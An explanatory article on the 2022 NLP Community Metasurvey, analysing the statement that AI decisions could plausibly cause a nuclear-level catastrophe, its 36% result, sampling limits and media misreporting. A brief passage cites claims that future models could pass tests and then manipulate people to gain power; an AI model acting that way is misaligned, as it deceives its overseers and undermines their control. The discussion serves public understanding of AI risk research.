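# The NLP Community Metasurvey and the 36% figure on nuclear-level AI catastrophe

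## What the survey asked, who answered and what they said

The NLP Community Metasurvey ran in May and June 2022. Among the natural language processing researchers who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with processing and producing human language. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the field's main conferences and journals, so a list of recent ACL authors comes close to a list of its active researchers. By 2022, large language models such as GPT-3 and PaLM had renewed debate among these researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI with the breadth of human ability.

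Julian Michael and ten co-authors, mainly at New York University and the University of Washington, ran the NLP Community Metasurvey. They released the results in August 2022 as a preprint, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). They published a revised version under the same title (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) in the proceedings of the ACL's annual meeting in Toronto, where they presented it as a poster in the "Reality Check" theme track. The 36% figure is the same in both versions. The later version moves the statement-by-statement discussion into an appendix and adds a long section on limitations, along with a remark that opinions may have shifted since mid-2022, partly because of GPT-4.

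Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Apple and the US National Science Foundation funded the study. Samuel Bowman, the professor responsible for it, was also working at the AI company Anthropic by the 2023 version. Michael later headed a safety lab at Scale AI and then worked on AI safety at Meta, according to his biography on Data Skeptic's podcast page, *The NLP Community Metasurvey*.

### A survey about what colleagues think

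Michael and his co-authors modeled their survey on the PhilPapers Surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their views on disputed questions in the field, and also had philosophers guess how their colleagues would answer. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that a field's received wisdom rests on "what most people think most people think", which may be quite different from what most people think.

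Michael and colleagues suspected that NLP researchers misjudge one another's opinions. Researchers learn what their field believes from invited talks, panel discussions and social media, which favour people who are already prominent or who enjoy arguing. A junior researcher may then drop a good topic because they wrongly think reviewers dislike it, or an author may spend pages defending a claim that nearly every reader already accepts. In *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey*, Michael (2022) invited linguists to take part and described the aim as exposing the difference between "what people think" and "what people think people think".

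The catastrophe statement was one of 32 that respondents could agree or disagree with. Others concerned peer review, carbon footprints, the influence of private companies and whether language models understand language. The team brainstormed a long list, voted, and kept roughly the top 30. They looked for issues on which researchers disagreed in public, and they phrased each one as an opinion that somebody in the field might voice. Michael and colleagues concede that this made the statements blunt, and that blunt wording can push answers one way or the other.

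Michael first tested the wording in six pilot rounds in February and March 2022, with about 26 people from computer science and linguistics departments, mostly in the United States. Some of the groups leaned towards AI ethics and others towards machine learning. After taking the survey, each group joined a video call to say which statements seemed leading, which ones they might have refused to answer and what might have made them give up halfway. The team revised the statements and instructions accordingly.

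### The wording of the catastrophe statement

The statement was the last of four in a section on AGI and major risks. It was a single sentence with no scenario or definition, and each phrase affects what agreeing with it meant.

It begins "It is plausible that". This makes it a statement about what could happen. A respondent could agree while thinking the catastrophe unlikely, and nobody had to supply a probability or rank the danger against others. (Michael and colleagues caution that readers may take "plausible" as anything from possible to likely.)

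The cause is "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems". This is broader than the section's title might suggest, because the statement does not mention AGI. It would cover a superhuman machine pursuing its own ends, but also ordinary software that misreads a radar signal at a critical moment. Taken literally, the phrase excludes harm that people do on purpose with AI as their tool. If a terrorist uses a language model to help design a weapon, the decision is the terrorist's. Mass unemployment through automation also seems to fall outside it, and the survey had a separate statement for the effects of automation.

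"This century" covers about 78 years from the date of the survey. A respondent who expected no such catastrophe before 2090 could still agree, so agreement does not imply a view about the next decade or about the systems of 2022.

The last phrase, "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", sets a minimum severity. Human extinction would qualify, but the statement doesn't require it. The catastrophe could be of any kind if it were bad enough, including an all-out nuclear war set off by an AI system. Anything less severe doesn't count, including accidents that might kill a great many people. Respondents had to decide for themselves how to compare catastrophes, whether by deaths, lasting damage to civilisation or something else.

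Respondents saw only this full sentence. For readers' convenience, Michael and colleagues put a shorter label above it in their charts, "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". The label omits the word "plausible" and the time limit.

### How respondents could answer

The scale had four answers: "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" and "disagree". Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option so that people would work out which side they were on. The instructions told respondents to choose a "weakly" answer even for a marginal leaning, so someone whose reaction was "it depends, but on balance yes" was meant to choose "weakly agree".

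People who could not place themselves on either side had three ways out. They could mark "insufficiently informed on the issue" if they did not understand the subject well enough to have an opinion, "question is ill-posed" if they rejected the choice or found no coherent meaning in the statement, or "prefer not to say". The published percentages leave these opt-out answers aside. For every statement the calculation is

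agreed = (agree + weakly agree) ÷ (agree + weakly agree + weakly disagree + disagree)

which means that full and marginal agreement count the same, and that a person who thought the whole sentence confused does not count at all.

At the end of each section, respondents predicted what share of people answering on the agree/disagree scale would mark "agree" or "weakly agree" for each statement. They chose one of five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. The predictions were about everyone with at least two publications in core ACL venues in the previous three years, which was also the survey's target population. To calculate an average prediction, Michael and colleagues treated each band as its midpoint, so a guess of 20–40% counted as 30%.

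The team estimated that the survey would take about 20 minutes. Respondents gave an opinion and a prediction on each of 32 statements, which left less than 20 seconds per answer, not counting the questions about their job, years in the field and so on. Michael and colleagues think it likely that people answered fairly quickly, and that some replaced a hard question with a similar, easier one.

### Who answered

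The team advertised the survey on the ACL's membership mailing list, and four of them handed out flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They posted on Twitter, where more than 100 people shared the original announcement, and in several Slack channels, one of which had over 470 members. They also sent personal invitations to 568 authors who had published at least eight qualifying papers since 2019. To encourage responses, they promised to give $10 per respondent to whichever of four charities the respondent chose. The largest sum, $1,650, went to a fund run by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and $1,140 went to the Distributed AI Research Institute.

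In all, 480 people completed the survey. Of these, 327 reported the two or more recent ACL publications that put them in the target population, and every percentage that Michael and colleagues publish refers to those 327. They counted 6,323 people who met the criterion during the survey period, which makes the sample about 5% of the population. (The instructions gave respondents an earlier, lower count of about 5,650.)

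The United States was overrepresented among these 327 respondents, and Asia and the Pacific were underrepresented. Michael and colleagues compared the respondents with the ACL's membership statistics from summer 2021, an imperfect stand-in because some members don't publish and some authors aren't members. The United States supplied 58% of respondents against 35% of ACL members. Asia and the Pacific supplied 8% against 26%, and within that region China had 3% against 9%, India 1% against 5% and Japan 0.8% against 5%. The team noticed the lack of answers from China while the survey was still open. One of them posted the survey on the Chinese platform WeChat, and many of the personal invitations went to authors in Asia, but few people replied. Men made up 67% of respondents and women 25%, roughly in line with attendance at an earlier ACL conference.

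Of the respondents, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry. They were fairly senior, with 41% being faculty or senior managers and 39% having more than 20 NLP publications. Students made up 35% of respondents, compared with 53% of ACL members, but this difference is hard to interpret because a person with two recent papers is already further along than the average student member.

Most commonly, respondents found the survey through Twitter (37%), followed by the ACL's email (21%) and other mailing lists and Slack channels (19%). About three quarters of respondents used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP, which Michael and colleagues regard as one of the largest likely sources of bias. They did not reweight the answers to correct for any of these imbalances, so the 36% is an unweighted share of the people who replied.

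### The result

Among respondents who took a side on the catastrophe statement, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. Respondents predicted, on average, that 37% would agree. Women and members of underrepresented minorities agreed more often than other respondents. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

Between about 94 and 118 of the 327 respondents agreed with this statement, which is 29% to 36% of the whole sample. The exact number is uncertain because the 36% figure excludes people who opted out of answering. Michael and colleagues chart the opt-outs for this statement without printing a number, but they report that opt-outs stayed below 20% on every statement. The lower estimate assumes that almost a fifth of respondents opted out, and the higher one assumes that nobody did.

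The paper also does not give exact figures for how firmly these people agreed. It shows the split between "agree" and "weakly agree" only as coloured segments of a bar, though the split could matter a good deal. Michael and colleagues do give the breakdown for another statement, that funding and jobs in NLP would fall by at least half within ten years. In that case, 30% agreed at least weakly, but only 7% chose "agree" outright. Answers to the catastrophe statement may have divided differently.

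The other three statements in the section give some sense of where the 36% sits.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale machine learning is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly bring change this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or beyond | 73% | 57% |
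| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, or worse | 36% | 37% |

The last two rows are the most useful to compare. Both statements are about what is plausible this century, but twice as many respondents agreed with the one about automation. The word "plausible" was therefore not enough to make most respondents accept the statement about catastrophe. Many found vast economic upheaval believable but did not agree that a disaster on the scale of nuclear war was plausible.

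Answers to the two AGI statements were closely related. Of the respondents who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% also saw recent work as a significant step towards it, compared with 37% of those who did not think it should be a priority. Answers to all four statements were positively correlated, but belief in large effects did not depend on an interest in AGI, as 23% of respondents accepted the Industrial Revolution comparison and rejected the idea that AGI should be a priority. Michael and colleagues did not define AGI or AI, and told respondents to use the terms as they thought the field should use them.

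The survey was designed to find out what researchers think their colleagues believe. The catastrophe statement was one of those they predicted well, with a gap of only one point between predicted and actual agreement. Some gaps were much larger. Respondents expected 47% agreement with the claim that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem, but only 17% agreed. They also underestimated belief in an AI-driven industrial revolution by 16 points.

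Individual predictions were much less accurate than the average prediction, though. Across the whole survey, respondents who called themselves "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest average error of any group, at 20.9 percentage points. Those who called themselves "slightly confident" had the smallest, at 18.5 points.

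## How the AI Index and the news reported the figure

News outlets mostly reported the catastrophe result using the paper's chart label, "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", which no respondent had seen. The label did little harm in the paper because Michael and colleagues printed the full statement beside it. On its own, it is a different claim because it omits "plausible" and "this century", and readers have to guess the time frame. "Nuclear-level" is also looser than the statement's comparison with all-out nuclear war. Readers might count a single bomb or a reactor meltdown as a nuclear-level catastrophe, and some will think the catastrophe itself has to be nuclear.

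The label for the neighbouring result, on automation, added to the confusion about timing. It was "AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change", but respondents had judged only whether automation could plausibly transform society "in this century". Journalists usually quoted this 73% result together with the 36%, so readers could easily conclude that researchers expected the catastrophe soon as well.

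### First reports in 2022

The survey first made the news in 2022, when journalists were working from the preprint. Felton (2022) covered it for the science site IFLScience that September, in *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*. The article keeps "plausible" and "this century" from the statement's wording, and it explains that respondents had co-authored at least two recent publications in computational linguistics. Its framing is less careful. The subheading refers to "36 percent of a field", although only about 5% of the target population had answered. Felton also presents the result as a view about AGI, which the statement doesn't mention, and paraphrases the catastrophe as "humanity's destruction", which is more than the statement requires.

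The lifestyle site Best Life built its story around the *Terminator* films. *36% of Scientists Are Afraid Robots May Inflict "Judgment Day" on Humans* nevertheless quotes nearly the whole statement, credits New York University and gives the correct number of respondents, 327. It also repeats a comment Julian Michael made to The Times that fits badly with the headline. Michael thought some respondents probably had "sci-fi renegade AI scenarios" in mind, but others were definitely thinking of more familiar geopolitical disasters, such as a mistake by a nuclear warning system that relies on machine learning.

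Both headlines exaggerate. Anyone who read past them could still learn roughly what the researchers had agreed to, but that became harder the following spring.

### The 2023 AI Index

In April 2023 Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, its annual compilation of data on AI. Chapter 8, on public opinion, consists mainly of other organisations' polls of the general public. It also has a six-page "narrative highlight" on how NLP researchers feel about AI, and all of the highlight's survey data come from the Metasurvey.

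Stanford HAI correctly described the origin of the data. In the highlight, it attributes the survey to "a group of American researchers", dates it to May and June 2022 and links to the paper in a footnote. But the charts show only the paper's short labels, and the highlight does not include the full catastrophe statement. In the accompanying text, Stanford HAI contrasts the 73% who thought AI might soon transform society with the "only 36%" who "feel that AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe".

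The highlight is also unclear about whom the percentages describe. Stanford HAI reported that 480 people completed the survey and that 68% of them had the required two publications. Both numbers are right, but the highlight doesn't make clear that the results come only from that 68%, or 327 people. The charts give each result as a percentage "of respondents", without a note that the calculation leaves out everyone who declined to take a side. Stanford HAI also called the survey one of the most complete pictures of the attitudes of "AI researchers", though the survey sampled only one branch of AI.

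Stanford HAI did not emphasise the 36% figure. The chapter opens with a page of main findings, where the entry on NLP researchers reports that 77% thought private AI firms had too much influence, 41% thought NLP should be regulated and 73% expected that AI could soon bring revolutionary change. The catastrophe figure appears 15 pages later, introduced by the word "only". The table of contents of the 2024 AI Index lists no highlight on NLP researchers.

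### News coverage in April 2023

Journalists put the 36% figure in their headlines at a time of unusual alarm about AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and later that month Elon Musk and many others had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. But respondents had answered the survey about half a year before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

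On 10 April, Fortune published *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’* (Bove, 2023), which reported the result as the finding of "a new Stanford report" and ended with the pause letter. Fox News published *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Koberg, 2023) the same day. Neither article said when the survey took place, so a reader of either could reasonably have thought that researchers were reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

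The most common factual mistake was to credit the survey to Stanford. Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that Stanford's institute had conducted it as part of the AI Index. Bove named Stanford's report as the source but referred to "the Stanford researchers surveyed", implying that the respondents worked there. Readers who want to check the figure need the Metasurvey paper, which gives the response rate, the exclusions and the actual question, but neither article names it. Koberg correctly explained that the AI Index was highlighting a study by researchers from three universities.

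Some news coverage also presented the respondents, who specialized in one branch of AI, as experts on AI as a whole. Bove defined natural language processing as "the branch of computer science concerned with developing A.I.", which would make almost any AI researcher an NLP researcher. The survey's question about regulation was limited to NLP systems. The AI Index reported that 41% agreed governments should regulate them, but Futurism wrote that only 41% wanted regulation of AI.

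The label's phrase "nuclear-level" caused a different misunderstanding. In *1/3rd of scientists fear AI decisions could spark nuclear-level disaster*, Reich reported the result for The Jerusalem Post, then asked how AI could lead to "a nuclear catastrophe" and observed that the survey had not exactly explained this. No explanation was needed, because nuclear war was only the measure of how bad the catastrophe would have to be. The article goes on to discuss whether ChatGPT could help somebody build a nuclear bomb. That would be human misuse of AI, which the statement's wording excludes, as Reich had noted a few paragraphs earlier. Futurism also distinguished AI decisions from human misuse, and called the distinction an important caveat.

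Koberg's article is only partly accurate about how certain the researchers were. Its headline has researchers "predict" that AI could lead to catastrophe, although the survey did not ask for a prediction about AI. The text does mention that more researchers disagreed with the statement than agreed, which few of the other reports do, but it misquotes the statement as "It is possible that", where the original has "plausible". This makes the sceptics sound more dismissive than they were, because the 64% denied only that a catastrophe was plausible, and denying that it is possible would mean ruling it out altogether.

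The worst distortion came from a press release by Atlas VPN, a company that sells an internet privacy service. Other sites reprinted it, as in Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe* and Tampa Free Press' *AI Could Cause A ‘Nuclear-Level Catastrophe’ New Stanford Study Finds*. Its first sentence says that over a third of "credible AI experts" believe AI "will cause" a nuclear-level catastrophe before the century ends. It correctly includes the time limit, which most of the coverage had left out, but "will cause" turns a judgement about what is plausible into a forecast. Someone who gave such a catastrophe a 5% chance could consistently have agreed with the survey's statement but would reject the press release's version.

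Atlas VPN seems to have assembled the release from earlier articles. The text that Electronic Specifier reprinted quotes the statement with Koberg's "possible" and repeats a typing error from the Fox News article, "a least as bad". Its sentence about the 41% who wanted regulation is almost identical to Futurism's, and both the release and the Futurism article end by advising the reader to buckle up. If so, whoever wrote the release worked from the AI Index and other people's summaries, and perhaps never opened the paper.

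The release also repeats the sample of 480 from the AI Index. Using 480 in place of 327 doesn't change the percentage, but it makes the survey look almost half as large again. A reader who multiplies the two numbers will conclude that about 173 researchers agreed with the statement, when the real number was at most 118. (The percentage itself is also easy to get wrong. The paper's chart prints the average prediction, 37%, directly above the actual 36%, so somebody who copies the upper number is reporting what respondents thought their colleagues would say.)

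Al Jazeera got the survey's basic facts right. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, cited Al Jazeera's report that the survey covered 327 experts in natural language processing and took place in May and June of the previous year, months before ChatGPT came out.

### The figure in arguments

Common Dreams used the survey to argue for concern about AI. Its article opens with the 36% who "worry" about a nuclear-level catastrophe, then turns to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had told CBS News that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". Hinton also thought that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. The article describes him as "far from alone", citing the 57% of surveyed researchers who saw recent progress as a move towards AGI and the 58% who called AGI an important concern. Neither result supports Hinton's timetable, since the survey had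 no question about when AGI might arrive.

Improve the News, a site that sets opposing arguments side by side, used the figure as a premise in the debate about the pause letter. One side argued that if a third of researchers are warning of a major catastrophe, "it's time to take a pause". The other argued that AI could help with problems such as inequity and climate change, and that a pause would solve nothing. The survey isn't enough to support the argument for a pause, because agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible is much weaker than warning of one. The statement about catastrophe was also one of 32, none of which proposed a pause.

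Researchers have also cited the figure, not always more accurately than journalists who had only the AI Index to go on. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the survey, used it in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), an overview for a broad audience. The paper quotes the catastrophe statement in full, which almost no news reports did, but mistakenly gives the sample as 480 researchers.

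Bowman's use of the result is more debatable than the sample size. In a passage on the difficulty of controlling language models, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* says that some experts believe future systems could pass their tests and then fail dramatically, for instance by manipulating people to gain power. Bowman then cites the survey as evidence that such concerns are "fairly broadly shared". But respondents who were thinking of a faulty warning system would have agreed with the catastrophe statement as readily as those who feared a manipulative machine, and the 36% figure doesn't separate the two groups.

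A more serious error appears in a law article, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue there that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not put off preventive measures against grave harm merely because the science is uncertain. They report in their introduction that over a third of "AI researchers" in a 2022 survey believed AI could trigger a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war, and that "these respondents" put the odds of an existential catastrophe that would end the species at 10% or higher.

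The introduction by Druzin and colleagues gives the impression that, in the Metasurvey, a third of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more. But nobody asked the Metasurvey's respondents for odds, and the statement was not specifically about extinction. The 10% apparently comes from a separate 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Druzin and colleagues cite in the same footnote. By merging the two, they described a group of researchers who hold both views, which no survey had found. The mistake need not undermine their legal argument, which requires only that the risk is real and its size uncertain. They also stress that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not consider it highly probable.

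## What the figure is said to show about researchers' concern

Some people who cite the 36% figure treat it as evidence that serious worry about AI is common among researchers. Others think it shows very little, since agreeing that something is plausible doesn't take much. Some respondents objected that the survey's statement was confused, because AI systems don't really make decisions.

### The case that concern is common

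Michael and colleagues describe the researchers who agreed as a substantial minority. They suggest that the NLP community may need to discuss such risks in depth because the stakes are so high. Their argument doesn't depend on a majority of researchers agreeing.

They also believe that 36% understates researchers' concern. Respondents left a lot of criticism of the statement in the survey's feedback box. Some wrote that the comparison to all-out nuclear war was far too strong and that they would have agreed with something milder. Julian Michael made the same point to New Scientist, according to *A third of scientists working on AI* (2022), a retelling of the magazine's report on the website of Foro CILAC, a Latin American science forum.

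The 36% figure probably understates researchers' concern about AI's harms in general. A researcher who expects AI to cause accidents that kill thousands of people is seriously concerned, but may well have disagreed with the statement. This doesn't mean that more than 36% thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, because the respondents who wanted a milder comparison had considered the comparison to nuclear war and rejected it.

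Some readers outside the team also found the result significant. One of the survey's organisers posted a summary, *Survey of NLP Researchers*, on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. A commenter there called it a "positive update", having expected fewer NLP researchers to take AGI seriously or consider it catastrophic. *Nuclear-level catastrophe* (2023), an essay on the blog dw2, emphasises that the 36% came from "a rather special group of people", all of whom had recently published in the field. That gives the figure more weight than the same percentage in a poll of the general public, although knowing how language models work doesn't make someone an expert on nuclear command or on how much damage a civilisation can survive.

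### The case that it shows little

To be counted in the 36%, a respondent only had to lean slightly toward agreeing that a catastrophe was plausible. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their percentages probably include many people who do not hold the stated view strongly. Even with this low threshold, 64% of those who took a side disagreed. Foro CILAC calls the survey's conclusion "terrifying", but ends by observing that one could find it encouraging that "only" 36% saw a catastrophic risk.

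This argument is weak because the 64%, like the 36%, includes people who only leaned towards their answer. A "no" is also hard to interpret because, as Michael and colleagues point out, people who would attack an opinion would not necessarily defend its opposite. Some surveys address this by showing a negated version of each statement to a random part of the sample, but Michael and colleagues decided against it because it would have complicated their analysis. So nobody knows how many respondents would have agreed that an AI catastrophe this century is *implausible*, and the share could be well under 64%.

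### The objection that AI does not decide anything

Some respondents rejected the statement's framing. They commented that nobody should discuss AI systems as if they had the agency to make decisions, because every such "decision" goes back to human ones. People choose the training data and the architecture, how to evaluate a system, and whether to deploy it. Blaming the system for a catastrophe would excuse the people who made those choices.

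Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought AI could plausibly contribute to an all-out nuclear war. But in comments on the survey quoted by the website BroBible, he added that people would also have to "do some dangerous things with military uses of AI technology". Oscar Maldonado, a lecturer in AI at the University of Surrey, went further in a later debate about whether AI could wipe out humanity. In MailOnline's *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’* (2023), he said that the issue was much more what people do to each other using AI than what AI can do to them.

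The objection seems right about responsibility, but it has little bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. If a general installs an unreliable warning system and it reports an attack that isn't happening, the general is to blame, but the false alarm may still lead to a launch. Scharre evidently saw no conflict between the two ideas. A respondent who shared the objection could therefore have agreed with the statement, disagreed with it, or marked it as ill-posed. Most respondents took a side, so they evidently found the statement clear enough to answer. But the published results don't show whether the word "decisions" raised or lowered the 36% figure.

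Other critics dislike the comparison with nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), argues that it is misleading to equate AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, and suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison. The article criticizes a one-sentence public statement from 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The criticism applies less directly to the Metasurvey, whose wording also covered a catastrophe that unfolded over decades. Still, a respondent who read "all-out nuclear war" in a hurry may have thought only of sudden disasters.

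### How likely is "plausible"?

Suppose two researchers answer the survey. One puts the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 2% but agrees with the statement because they take "plausible" to mean "not negligible". The other puts the risk at 20% but disagrees because they take "plausible" to mean "likely". The survey counts the first researcher as concerned and the second as a sceptic, even though the second thinks a catastrophe is ten times as probable.

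Both readings of the word are reasonable, but Michael and colleagues say they differ greatly, especially for a subject like global catastrophe. They add that all-out nuclear war may be too far from what respondents normally think about for them to give a well-calibrated answer.

The 36% therefore can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, or into the share of researchers who put that probability above 1%, 10% or any other threshold. It also can't be compared with results from surveys that asked for probabilities, such as AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, in which machine learning researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 14%.

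A commenter on *Survey of NLP Researchers* told the organisers that the survey's statements were hard to compare because they ranged from "will" to "is likely" to "plausible", and suggested standardising the wording. The commenter found "plausible" especially vague, since some people might take it to mean a chance of at least 1%, and others only that the thing was not completely impossible, or that they would accept it as the plot of a film. The organiser who wrote the post agreed that this was fair, and explained that much of the variation arose because participants in the pilot had nudged the team towards wordings that seemed controversial or open to debate.

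If the team adjusted its statements until they seemed debatable, the wording partly explains why responses were divided. The 36% figure is for a statement of intermediate strength. Far fewer people would presumably have agreed that AI *will* cause such a catastrophe, and more would have agreed that it is *possible* for AI to cause one.

Katja Grace has defended vague questions when discussing a later survey of AI researchers that she co-wrote. In a quotation that OODA Loop reprinted, she called a general belief in "a non-minuscule risk" much more telling than the exact percentage. If she is right, it hardly matters whether a researcher who agreed had 2% or 20% in mind. But this defence works better for a survey in which most researchers accept that the risk is more than minuscule. In the Metasurvey most respondents disagreed, and it isn't clear whether they were rejecting even a small risk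 or only a large one.

### What respondents were picturing

The feedback shows that respondents also had different events in mind. Michael and colleagues report that some thought it ridiculous that AI could cause a nuclear war, because nobody would give an AI the "big red button". Others thought that an AI system with a very minor role, as one indicator among many, could make a catastrophic mistake if geopolitical tensions were high enough.

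These two groups might not disagree about anything. Someone can be certain that no government will let a machine launch missiles and still worry about faulty data reaching the person who can. Both groups also seem to have taken the comparison with nuclear war literally. Pieuvre, a French-language Canadian news site, noted that the phrase could be read as a metaphor or as a reference to military AI. A respondent who took it literally and then dismissed the idea of an AI with a launch button was answering a narrower question than the one in the survey, and may never have considered a catastrophe without nuclear weapons.

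Confidence that AI will be kept from launching nuclear weapons is also open to dispute. According to BroBible, US military officials have been sceptical about arming drones with nuclear weapons, but Russia is reportedly developing a torpedo with autonomous capabilities that could deliver a nuclear strike on coastal cities.

In a LessWrong post, the organiser mentions a "pretty wide range of interpretations" in the comments, including a weapons launch caused by a robustness failure, in which a system goes wrong under conditions unlike those in its training data. Yet the organiser introduces the same result as "AGI could be catastrophic", although neither the survey statement nor this example requires AGI. Bausch (2023), a blogger, narrows the figure similarly, quoting it from Samuel Bowman's overview of language models and then immediately joking about models that manipulate people to acquire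 power.

Michael and colleagues think it best to treat answers to the survey as something between objective beliefs and signalling. People may agree with a statement because they think the received wisdom in their field neglects it, or because they recognise it as the slogan of a camp they belong to. They may also reject it because they dislike the camp. The catastrophe statement seems especially open to this, since by 2022 a well-known group was already warning about disasters from AI. An NLP researcher who found that group irritating had a reason to click "disagree" regardless of how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

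### Whether the researchers were afraid

Several headlines said the researchers feared a catastrophe, and Pieuvre wrote that more than a third of AI researchers were not optimistic by nature. The researchers' other answers suggest otherwise, since 87% agreed in the same survey that NLP research would have a positive impact on the world in the future. Of these optimists, 32% also agreed with the catastrophe statement. Among those who did not expect a positive impact, 60% agreed with it, though this group had at most about 43 people.

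The three percentages fit the overall result:

0.87 × 0.32 + 0.13 × 0.60 ≈ 0.36

The first product, about 28%, should equal the share of respondents who held both views, but Michael and colleagues give that share as 23% and don't explain the difference. A likely reason, though this is an inference, is that they calculated the 23% from all 327 respondents and the other percentages only from those who took a side. That would account for the gap if about one in six respondents had opted out of at least one of the two statements, which is possible given how many opted out overall.

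Depending on which number is right, roughly two thirds to four fifths of the people who agreed with the catastrophe statement also expected their field to do good. Most of them did not regret what they worked on, though they may still have been afraid.

Michael and colleagues offer two explanations for the overlap. Many respondents may not have taken "plausible" to mean likely, or they may have thought the potential benefits large enough to outweigh the danger. The overlap could also arise because the statement about benefits concerned NLP, while the one about catastrophe concerned AI and machine learning in general. A researcher who works on translation could expect translation to help people and automated weapons to be a disaster, without weighing one against the other.

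### Who agreed more often, and what else they thought

Agreement was 46% among women, compared with about 33% among everyone else, and 53% among people who considered themselves members of an underrepresented minority in NLP, compared with about 30% among everyone else. The 33% and 30% estimates assume that opt-outs were about equally common in every group.

These groups were small, with 81 women and 85 minority respondents, so each percentage has a margin of error of at least about 11 points. The groups may also overlap, because a woman could reasonably count herself as part of an underrepresented minority in NLP. Foro CILAC appears to have misreported the first result, 46% of women, as a majority.

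Michael and colleagues suggest that the higher rates reflect pessimism about society's ability to manage dangerous technology, perhaps because existing technology has harmed these groups disproportionately. In the preprint, they also suggested that minority respondents might worry that more powerful AI would affect minorities especially badly, or before it affected society as a whole, but they left this out of the published version. These explanations are conjecture, since the survey did not ask respondents for their reasons. The LessWrong commenter who found the gap interesting thought it might be due to different interpretations of "catastrophe".

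Knowing that a respondent belongs to either group also doesn't help much in predicting their answer. Michael and colleagues measured the relationship between answers and demographic groups with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The correlation between minority status and agreement with the catastrophe statement was +0.19. This was among the ten strongest demographic correlations in the survey, all of which were weak, and opinions varied more within groups than between them.

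The women's other answers make it less likely that they agreed because they were more impressed by the technology. Only 37% of women thought that a language model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 58% of men. Women were also more likely to call the carbon footprint of large models a major concern (78% against 51%) and to consider it unethical to release an easily misused system (74% against 53%). These are group averages, so the women who agreed about catastrophe may not be the ones who doubted that models understand. But together the answers suggest a general wariness about how people build and use AI more than a belief in imminent superintelligence.

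The sample as a whole shows a similar pattern. Michael and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds sets of answers that tend to vary together and ranks the sets by how much of the overall variation each accounts for. The catastrophe statement was among the five strongest items in the third component, which they labelled "Deep Learning Pessimism". The other four were the beliefs that most research on explainable models is on the wrong track, that the same is true of most research on interpreting black-box models, that most NLP research has dubious scientific value, and that NLP's future impact will not be good. The second component, "Concern about Fast Progress", centred on AGI, and the catastrophe statement was not among its top five items.

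Agreement with the catastrophe statement was related to views on AGI. It correlated positively with agreement with both AGI statements, and the catastrophe statement may have narrowly missed the top five of the second component. The third component explains only 5.2% of the variation, and Michael and colleagues, who chose the labels informally, warn that such clusters are probably not very useful for reasoning about individuals. The preprint also lists the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different sections of the survey, all at least 0.28 in size. None involves the catastrophe statement, so a researcher's answer to it was a poor guide to their opinions on the other topics.

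The responses are consistent with at least two kinds of concern. Some researchers may have agreed because they expected AI to become extremely powerful. Others may have thought that their colleagues were building systems nobody properly understood, and that someone would eventually put such a system in charge of something important.

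## Whether the respondents speak for AI experts, and what other surveys found

If the 327 respondents were a random sample of active NLP researchers, the 36% figure would be fairly precise. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.052

or about five percentage points, so somewhere between 31% and 41% of the field would agree with the catastrophe statement. (Opt-outs reduce the number of usable answers, but even if almost a fifth of respondents opted out, the margin would stay under six points.)

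But the respondents were not a random sample. Most of them followed a link from Twitter, a mailing list or an email, and the formula accounts only for chance variation in who gets sampled. It leaves out response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from people who don't.

Response bias could be very large here, because 95% of the target population did not take part. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 people in that population, and at most about 118 respondents agreed with the statement. The true share would be about 2% (118 ÷ 6,323) if everyone else in the population disagreed, and about 97% if everyone else agreed. These are logical limits, not plausible estimates, but any narrower range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

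If 20% of the researchers who didn't answer the survey would have agreed, the share for the whole field would be 21%. If 50% of them would have agreed, it would be 49%. The respondents' own answers barely affect the total, so 36% is a good estimate only if the researchers who didn't answer think much like those who did.

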